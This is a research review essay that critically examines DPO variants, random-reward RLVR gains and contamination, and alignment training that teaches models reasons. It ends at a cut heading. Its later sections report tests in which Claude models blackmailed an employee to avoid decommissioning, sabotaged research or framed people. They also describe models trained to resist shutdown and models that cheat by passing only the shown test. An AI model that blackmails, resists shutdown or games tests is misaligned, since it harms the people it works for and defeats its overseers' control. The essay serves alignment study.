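Li also found that a software fault had given every training run the same data order. Twelve of the 20 methods each had exactly the same final loss on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in accuracy Li reports for every method. After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs by at least 2.4 points. Three seeds are too few to settle the matter, but this result is evidence against the claim that no variant improves on DPO.

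The benchmark also limits the conclusion. On a harder set of mathematics problems, five of the trained models scored within 0.54 points of one another. On general reasoning tests, training barely changed the scores, so those tests could not distinguish the methods. None of the tests involved open-ended answers, where a correction for length would matter most.

### Tuning and data

Li used the default settings for each loss without tuning them. For SimPO, these were β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Because SimPO averages over tokens, a preferred answer can reach the margin only if its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected answer's. This means its tokens must be about 150 times as probable on average, which is practically impossible. These settings may have contributed to SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters. Trying larger values of β would test this.

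Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) show how much such settings can matter in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight losses and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no adjustable β. On a summarization task, adding β and tuning it raised ORPO's win rate by 7 points and ASFT's by 43, far more than the differences Li was trying to detect.

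After tuning, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO scored between 19.0 and 21.5 per cent on a chat benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The other four losses scored between 13.5 and 17.3 per cent. The top four are pairwise, meaning they depend on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The others are pointwise, meaning they push each answer's score up or down separately. If this difference had no bearing on performance, the pairwise losses would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places.

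Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. This broadly agrees with Li, but the choice of loss clearly made some difference in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't change how the answers rank. They formed this hypothesis after seeing this difference, then tested it with small artificial tasks and measurements on real data, and report that both support it.

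The preference data can matter as much as the loss. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied the same DPO loss to five public datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 50.1 across a broad set of benchmarks before DPO and between 50.2 and 54.0 afterwards, depending on the dataset. In four of the datasets, an independent reward model disagreed with 20 to 30 per cent of the preference labels. The reward model may be wrong in many of these cases, but the disagreement makes it harder to assume that a model trained on the labels learns what people value.

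### SimPO's rise at 7 billion parameters

Li also compared fewer methods at several model sizes. SimPO came last of five at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8 per cent against 83.9 for DPO. In the abstract, Li describes this reversal as "driven by model scale" and says a two-by-two factorial design confirmed it.

The design was meant to separate the effect of model size from the effect of LoRA, because Li had used full training for the smaller models and LoRA for the largest. LoRA adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, which takes fewer computing resources than full training.

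| | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | Run | Not run |
| LoRA | Run | Run |

At 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full training gave similar results, and SimPO was the worst method with both, so LoRA alone does not put SimPO first. LoRA might still do so in combination with a larger model, but testing this would require full training at 7 billion parameters, which Li did not run. Li acknowledges this gap in the body of the paper and calls such an effect unlikely. Engstrom and colleagues ran all four combinations in their experiments on PPO and TRPO, which allowed them to show that interactions of this kind can be large.

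Much of the reversal also depends on the rule for matching answers. Li's main scores use strict matching, which requires the answer to appear in a set format, while flexible matching accepts other formats.

| Method at 7 billion parameters | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |

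KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad. With flexible matching, SimPO falls from first place to fourth and DPO leads. Format had an even greater effect at 3 billion parameters. Before any of Li's training, the model of that size scored 10.7 per cent with strict matching and 62.9 per cent with flexible matching.

Li recognizes that format contributes to the reversal and attributes this to SimPO's lack of a reference model, which supposedly leaves a large enough model free to learn the format by itself. Li notes that reliance on a reference model goes with worse formatting across SimPO, DPO, IPO and KTO. But the last three all use a reference model, so the only contrast is between SimPO and the rest, and SimPO differs from them in other ways, including its averaging over tokens. Training SimPO at 7 billion parameters with a reference model added, and DPO with its reference model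 removed, would test the explanation directly.

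## Random rewards that improve mathematics scores

In preference training, a reward for answer length alone raised win rates about as much as a reward model fitted to human choices. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) went further and rewarded a model's answers to mathematics problems at random. The model's test score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Researchers have since offered several explanations for the gain from random rewards, and some of their results conflict.

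### Why random rewards should teach nothing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model of RLHF with a program that checks each answer by comparing it with an answer key or running code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term to a published training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. The program usually checks only the final answer, but rewarding correct answers is meant to make sound reasoning more common, because sound reasoning produces correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does.

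Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a PPO variant that compares answers within a group. It computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely.

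Now suppose that a coin flip decides each reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in a group always add up to zero. The rewards don't depend on what the answers contain, so all 16 answers have the same expected advantage, which must therefore be zero. A single update still changes the model, since some answers happen to be rewarded, but over many updates the changes should cancel out.

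Shao and colleagues point out that random rewards can't help a good model on the grounds that most of the rewarded answers are correct. When a coin flip decides the reward, most of the unrewarded answers are correct too, and training makes those less likely.

### Gains from almost any reward

Shao and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had specialized for mathematics. Its initial accuracy was 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They trained it for 300 steps with each of several rewards.

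| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The last row refers to a typesetting command that draws a box around the final answer. Random rewards also improved scores when the chance of a reward was 70, 30 or 0.1 per cent, though at different speeds.

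Models from the Llama and OLMo families, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse. The group also retested two published methods that need few or no correct answers, one of which trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Many papers on RLVR had drawn their conclusions mainly from Qwen models, so a higher MATH-500 score in those papers is weak evidence that the proposed reward taught the model to reason.

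### Clipping that amplifies reasoning in code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem and then writes the program's output itself, because it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers. Of the answers with code, 60.9 per cent were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues proposed that training amplifies a useful behaviour the model already has.

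They tested this by changing the habit directly. Making every answer begin with a promise to use Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, while the same opening lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 21.6 points. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. When they rewarded boxed answers only if these contained no Python, the gain from rewarding boxes disappeared. They thus manipulated the proposed mediator, which Ioffe and Szegedy never did for internal covariate shift. But rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500 when answers with Python earned nothing, so other habits must matter too.

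Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can favour a habit because of clipping, GRPO's limit on updates, which comes from PPO. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20 per cent from its old value, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away but not updates that would move it back. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally on average, so clipping leaves a net push back towards the old value.

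That push affects common and rare tokens differently. The net push turns downwards only when a token's probability passes a limit, which is 0.024 for a token that starts at 0.02. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach. Over many updates, this asymmetry could concentrate probability on whatever the model already tends to write. In the group's measurements, the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

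The direct test of clipping gave less clear results. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways, and none gave a reliable gain from random rewards. But when they removed clipping from the code and repeated the run with new seeds, the results varied widely and some runs reached high accuracy. The other two methods changed the batch sizes so that each batch of answers produced only one update. This kept clipping from taking effect, but it also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could itself explain the lack of a reliable gain.

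In June 2025 the group described this account as a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision instead presents the clipping bias as the explanation, although by then another group had published evidence against it. Shao and colleagues still describe reasoning in code as a case study of one habit that training can amplify.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

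Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model's original training data had included the test questions and their solutions, a problem known as contamination. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each question and checked whether the models could complete the question and answer it.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of question reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
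| MATH-500: correct answer from the partial question | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: rest of question reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench: correct answer from the partial question | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench questions came from a version released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5. The contrast is convincing evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500. It doesn't yet show that random rewards raise the score by helping the model recall those questions.

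To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems by combining random numbers and operations, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 or 10 steps. Rewarding accurate answers steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding inaccurate answers quickly ruined performance. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than Qwen's mathematical ability.

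However, their clean test differs from MATH-500 in more than contamination. Long calculations with decimals are a different task, and a habit such as writing code might help less with them. A closer comparison would use new problems of the same kind as the old ones. Shao and colleagues had such results from AIME, an American school competition. On the 2024 questions, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. This fits contamination well, although each year's set has only 30 questions.

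### Entropy and model strength

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, challenged both the clipping explanation and the contamination explanation. In their training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. They also calculated that, with typical settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

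That calculation compares sizes but not directions. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, while the correction from clipping can push in the same direction at every step. Over hundreds of updates, the correction may therefore have more effect than the larger unclipped part, which keeps reversing.

Their experiments are harder to dismiss. They used the same hyperparameters as Shao and colleagues and repeated the training several times with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, roughly the opposite of the earlier result. The two groups used different prompts, and both saw large differences between runs, so neither result is conclusive.

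Chen and colleagues also examined entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Lower entropy, which makes a model's outputs more predictable, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gains from random rewards. Accuracy also improved in unclipped runs where entropy rose, and on harder training problems entropy could fall without any improvement. Lower entropy had been a possible explanation because clipping reduces entropy under random rewards, and other researchers had reported gains from training models to have lower entropy.

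Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, correct rewards would give those answers a combined advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

n(G − n) / G

Random rewards lose this amount on average. For a group of 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues also prove that, once most answers are correct, rewarded wrong answers make up a shrinking share of the loss.

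However, the formula gives the same loss of 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct. More importantly, the average loss equals the entire useful signal for every n, so no signal is left to train the model. The calculation may help explain why scores fluctuate less in strong models, but it does not explain why scores rise.

Comparing models gives the explanation some support. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training with random rewards, before its training broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. Random rewards can therefore help models outside the Qwen family, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against contamination. But they also report that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on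 MATH-500, so the result can't rule it out.

### A memorization shortcut

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination inside the trained network. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. In a Llama model, both rose. Yan and colleagues infer that Qwen was learning a shortcut from question to memorized answer, and that this weakened its general command of language. The training they measured rewarded wrong answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about random rewards.

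They then selected questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on the selected MATH-500 questions fell from 98 to 86 per cent, but on LiveMathBench it stayed at 70 per cent.

The first figure is hard to interpret because of how Yan and colleagues selected the questions. They treated every newly solved MATH-500 question as recalled, so the figure can't be used to separate recall from better reasoning. They also chose only questions that the original model had failed, yet it solved 78 per cent of them in this test. Many of the earlier failures were probably due to chance or to the settings of the first evaluation.

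Yan and colleagues got better evidence from a more selective intervention. They built a detector for questions likely to trigger recall and halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it fired. The detector fired on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions, and with the intervention the model got 19 of the 128 wrong. It never fired on 100 LiveMathBench questions or 30 from AIME 2025. Some of the gain on MATH-500 therefore seems to depend on activity specific to contaminated questions. The other 109 answers stayed correct, so either the shortcut also uses other parts of the network or much of the gain has another source.

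### What the starting model can reach

Contamination can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems to train versions of an OLMo model saved at different stages of its original training. Random rewards added an average of 4.3 points to the version saved at the end of pretraining, the main stage. They added 26.8 points to a version saved shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more selective data. That version's starting accuracy was 13.5 per cent.

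The runs behind that average differed widely by seed. Four of the eight reached 59 to 77.5 per cent accuracy and account for most of the gain. Across twelve versions saved during this later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Random rewards can produce large gains on new problems, but they do not do so reliably.

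Mao and colleagues also tested whether the difference between the two versions came from the answers each version generated. They collected answers from both, assigned random rewards, and trained each version on the same answers with the same rewards, 16 times for each combination.

| Source of the answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, shortly afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Version from the end of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
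| Version saved shortly afterwards | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. Both versions had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn rewards, so Chen and colleagues' damage calculation cannot explain the difference.

Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs finished at 68.5 per cent accuracy on real problems, up from 20.5 per cent. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. The model apparently needed a cue about the kind of task but not a solvable problem.

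Mao and colleagues explain these results by the model's "reachability", defined as the highest expected performance it can attain from its current state under a given kind and amount of training. Reachability is useful to measure and differs from current accuracy, but saying that a model improves because improvement is within its reach doesn't identify the process. They leave the exact mechanism open and allow that the model may only be learning a more reliable way of producing answers it could already produce.

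### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these accounts explain different things. Clipping could be how random rewards push a model in a consistent direction. Reasoning in code and recalling answers are behaviours that this push may strengthen, and reachability concerns which models respond. Wu and colleagues combine two of these accounts, arguing that clipping favours memorized answers because the model already gives those answers high probability.

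Qwen's use of code may also be connected to recall. When it completed partial questions, some of its solutions contained Python, so it may have learned to write code from published solutions. But recall of exact answers doesn't fully explain its accuracy. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, although it stopped using code when they rewrote the questions as different stories.

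Two groups ran nearly the same comparison on clipping and got conflicting results. The OLMo results also conflict with the claim that only contaminated tests show gains, though contamination could still explain most of Qwen's gains on MATH-500. The idea that random rewards favour accurate models fits poorly with the results for an OLMo model that started at 13.5 per cent accuracy.

A factorial experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train one Qwen model with and without clipping, keep the number of updates equal, and test every run on both old problems and new ones written in the same style. They would need far more than the usual handful of seeds because the runs vary so much.

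### Low baselines and misread answers

Part of the gain of about 21 points, which the explanations above take for granted, may come from a starting score that was too low. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with the developers' official figures and with standardized evaluations from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had substantially understated the original model's accuracy. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly evaluated.

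The comparison is not always between equivalent prompts, since some of the official figures come from prompts that include worked examples. But a method that is said to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt. Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy drops sharply when the question is in the official chat format, and that training with rewards mostly restored the accuracy it had without that format. The web article *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the group that ran the random-reward experiments, reports that the model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with a meaningless prompt than with the default one. That is nearly as much as the model gained from random rewards.

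The program that reads the answers can also create a gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined models that were trained on mathematics and also improved on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Developers often take such improvements as a sign that reasoning skills transfer. In one example, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marked the original model wrong.

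Lyu scored the same stored outputs twice, once with answer-reading programs copied from public code and once with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either form. The average gain across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models was 22.5 points with the copied programs and 4.0 with the other. Answer format accounted for 82 per cent of the reported gain, or 77 per cent when independent language models read the answers instead.

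These figures don't apply to all RLVR results. Lyu chose the prompts and ran some of the programs on tests their authors hadn't used them for, so the gains are not the ones the developers published. Format explained almost none of the gain for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe. It also explained almost none of the gain on ordinary mathematics problems when the program read only boxed answers, because the original and trained models both already boxed nearly all their answers. Format errors therefore weaken the claim that reasoning transfers to other subjects more than the claim that mathematics scores improve.

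### What correct rewards add

Correct rewards improve accuracy more than random ones on problems the model cannot have memorized. On the new arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model, so training did more than make its occasional successes more frequent. Llama did not pass that mark. The gap between correct and random rewards was largest for the OLMo version from the end of pretraining, which started at 2.5 per cent accuracy. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3.

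Correct rewards also seem to work differently, even on MATH-500. With random rewards, Qwen's use of code rose and stayed high. With correct rewards, it rose and then gradually fell, while the accuracy of answers written without code improved. Correct rewards still produced a gain when answers containing Python received no reward. Subtracting 21.4 from 29.1 therefore doesn't show that correct answers contributed only 7.7 points. Both kinds of training may produce the same easy gains in different ways, just as two components that substitute for each other can both look useless in an ablation.

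A high score is nevertheless a poor guide to how much the model learned from correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment that reversed the rewards for a proportion of the questions. When 40 per cent were reversed, Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent when none were reversed. When half were reversed, which on average removes all information about correctness, it learned nothing. This model therefore needed some information about which answers were correct, but a little was enough for most of the gain.

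Higher accuracy doesn't establish that the reasoning has improved, since rewards based only on final answers also reinforce correct answers reached by faulty steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that RLVR can raise accuracy while measures of reasoning quality fall. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, however, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, and two such measures also rose, from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42. The study suggests that reasoning improves when a task can't be solved without it. This would explain why the results differ between tasks, but the tasks also differ in ways other than difficulty.

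## Alignment training that teaches a model reasons

Rewarding correct answers does not reliably improve the reasoning behind them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also trained models on reasoning, using text that explains why one action is better than another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that this reduced misbehaviour far more than training on examples of good behaviour did. They tested parts of their explanation for this difference, but several other explanations still fit the results.

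### The blackmail test and the training sets

The test places a model in a fictional workplace, where it reads emails and uses software tools on its own. In one scenario, the model learns that an employee, Kyle, is about to decommission it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Two other scenarios tempt it to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of runs.

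Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the unethical option, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for instance to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The choices were as good as before, but the responses discussed ethics more. Training on these responses brought the rate down to about 3 per cent.

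Another training set looked much less like the test: a user faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval.

| Added training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good choices in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
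| The same, with more ethical deliberation | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical deliberation | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice set worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on the advice set also had the best overall score on an automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the blackmail rate without a comparable improvement on that assessment.

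Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that newer Claude models still misbehave in scenarios built to expose failures.

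### What the comparisons leave unexplained

The drop from 15 to 3 per cent shows that something in the responses matters besides the choice they demonstrate. The advice result shows that useful training data need not resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning. In their closing discussion, they restate this hypothesis as a lesson, writing that "the model must learn why that behavior makes sense". They acknowledge, under limitations, that they lack a complete explanation for several of the findings.

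Their ablation of the steps that produced the advice data complicates this account. Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, and answered it after being told to follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reread the answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. The rate of unethical choices was 2 per cent when the questions weren't revised, which is within the margin of error, and 19 per cent when the answers weren't rewritten, which is hardly better than with no extra training.

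The unrewritten answers already gave advice about ethical dilemmas, presumably with reasons, so advice with some ethical content was not enough. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have made the answers clearer or longer, or brought their conclusions closer to the constitution.

That leaves better or longer responses as a rival explanation. The amount of training text cannot explain the advice result, since the advice set was much smaller. Kutasov and colleagues also got similar results in a subset of comparisons when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. But those transcripts could still differ in length or quality. In the near-test scenarios, the added instruction could have changed length and quality as well as the amount of deliberation.

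A model can also improve by imitating a stronger writer, but that is less likely here because Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data it was trained on. When it wrote that data, however, Sonnet 4 had the text of the constitution and a draft to improve, and it had neither during the test. Training may have taught it to do unaided what it could already do with that help.

The model might also behave better because it recognises the test. Sonnet 4 finished its pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario was not in its pretraining data. But training on thousands of similar scenarios could still teach a model to recognise this kind of temptation and behave well only in those cases, which would fit the poor results on the wider assessment. The advice data looks much less like a test, and training on it improved behaviour in a wider range of situations. Even so, training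 on dilemmas might make a model better at recognising any staged dilemma, and a lower rate of misbehaviour cannot rule that out. Researchers would need to measure, before and after the training, how often the model treats a scenario as a possible test.

### Training with the reasons taken out

A more direct test would change only the reasons and keep the recommendations and the writer the same. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) came close to this in a small independent study, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. GPT-4.1 wrote answers to everyday questions that gave weight to animal suffering. It also wrote "stripped" versions that kept the practical recommendations but replaced most of the moral reasons with ordinary practical ones. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the answers with moral reasons showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts than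 one trained on the stripped answers.

This rules out the recommendations alone as the cause. But the score measured how much concern for animals the answers expressed, and the stripped training text expressed less of it by design. Anthropic's test is stricter in this respect because it measures what the model does.

A second experiment used a trivial habit, putting the final answer in a box. The researchers trained a Qwen model on boxed answers to mathematics questions and checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions.

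| Training text | Other answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers with a neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| Boxed answers with the rule stated | 94.5% |

The stated rule was that the model always boxes its final answer. The neutral sentence said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, yet it produced 62 per cent of the gain. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, with the weakest reaching 21.5 per cent. If de la Fuente and Conmy had compared only the first and last rows, they would have credited the whole gain to the rule. They write that they cannot explain the neutral sentence's effect.

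The rule itself may work simply because, once the model has written that it boxes its answers, boxing the answer is the natural continuation. Supplying that sentence at test time does make boxing more likely. Something similar could happen in the blackmail test. After the advice training, Claude lists its options in its written reasoning and rejects blackmail as manipulative. This shows that the proposed mediator changed, but not that the change prevents the blackmail. Stopping the trained model from writing any ethical discussion before it acts would help test whether it does.

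Training on reasons can strengthen bad behaviour too. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on answers arguing that it should not be shut down, the version trained on the most explicit reasons resisted shutdown most in new scenarios. Training on reasons therefore seems to spread whatever behaviour the reasons support, and the model need not gain any general skill in ethics. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 also produced stronger traits than the small model's own rewrites of the same first drafts, so imitation of a stronger writer remains a serious alternative explanation in other set-ups.

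Another comparison found no advantage for reasons over actions. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models in moral reasoning and then attacked them with prompts that push a model into a different persona. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the training cut the average damage to its ethical score from 0.162 to 0.031, about as much as training on actions did. Attacks framed as fiction still worked on the trained models.

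### Changing what a model expects of AIs

The remaining rival explanation is that training changes how a model expects AIs to behave. Kutasov and colleagues favour this explanation for part of their results. Sonnet 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar setting the model may fall back on its pretraining text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In one sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved noticeably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

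To change those expectations, they trained a base model on documents discussing the constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AIs, then gave it general conversation training. Its blackmail rate was 19 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained without the documents. These figures cover only blackmail and come from an earlier stage of training, so they are not comparable with the 22 per cent above. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model is unlikely to have been imitating specific answers.

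This experiment does not show whether the stories work by giving the model a new picture of AIs or by teaching it ethics, because they also narrate their characters' reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features the stories need, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. They also found that models that remembered the constitution better blackmailed less, but the amount of document training varied between those models and could have improved both their memory and their behavior.

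In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with tighter controls. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving well in difficult situations for one model and badly for the other. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written the synthetic documents to match one set of questions and held out a second set.

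| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The two kinds of extra document covered the same situations in nearly equal numbers, so the large gap between the last two rows must come from their content. This is stronger evidence than a comparison against no extra documents. The benefit also lasted. After identical further training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

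Tice and colleagues conclude that descriptions of AI become self-fulfilling, but the evidence is much better for descriptions of good behaviour than of bad behaviour. Documents about misaligned AIs added only 6 points on the matched questions and nothing on the others. Random guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model and the model trained on these documents may have had only weak preferences. After further training, the model trained on these documents even did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues' post hoc explanation is that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later. The error bars reflect differences between prompts, not between training runs.

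The experiment also does not show whether reasons matter. The synthetic documents explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so a model could learn from the example, the explanation or both. Training on documents with the same actions but no explanations would separate the two effects.

Model Spec Midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains a model on both documents and demonstrations. De la Fuente and Conmy describe one version, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is trained first on synthetic documents and then on Claude-written answers that apply a philosophy of impermanence. This is meant to make the model care less about its own survival. The natural comparison is a model trained on the same answers without the documents.

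De la Fuente and Conmy gave both models further training on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the model without the documents had lost 88 per cent of its improvement on tests that tempt a model to murder or to copy itself out of the company's control, compared with 39 per cent for the model with the documents. Each figure comes from a single run. The documents seem to make the behaviour last longer, but the comparison does not show whether this is because they supply reasons, a description of AIs or simply more training on the same theme.

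### The same responses under a different instruction

Inoculation prompting, which two groups described in October 2025, is meant to stop a model from learning a bad habit during training. Researchers add an instruction asking for that habit to the training prompts, leave the responses unchanged, and remove the instruction after training.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated by passing only the test shown in the question. Normally the model learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the given test, it cheated less afterwards and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training.

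The other group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), studied emergent misalignment in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The group compared four instructions added to the same insecure code.

| Instruction during training | Prevented broad misbehaviour |
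|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The assistant's code often contains subtle errors | Yes |
| Users often ask the assistant for code | No |
| A meaningless string of symbols | No |

The third instruction was a placebo, worded much like the second but without mentioning the fault. The responses were identical in all four cases, so their quality, length and author cannot explain the difference. Any of these could explain the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where the responses themselves changed. The placebo also rules out the mere presence of an extra instruction, at least in this experiment. The remaining explanation is the meaning of the instruction, which is much closer to the proposed mechanism.

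### Why the instruction works

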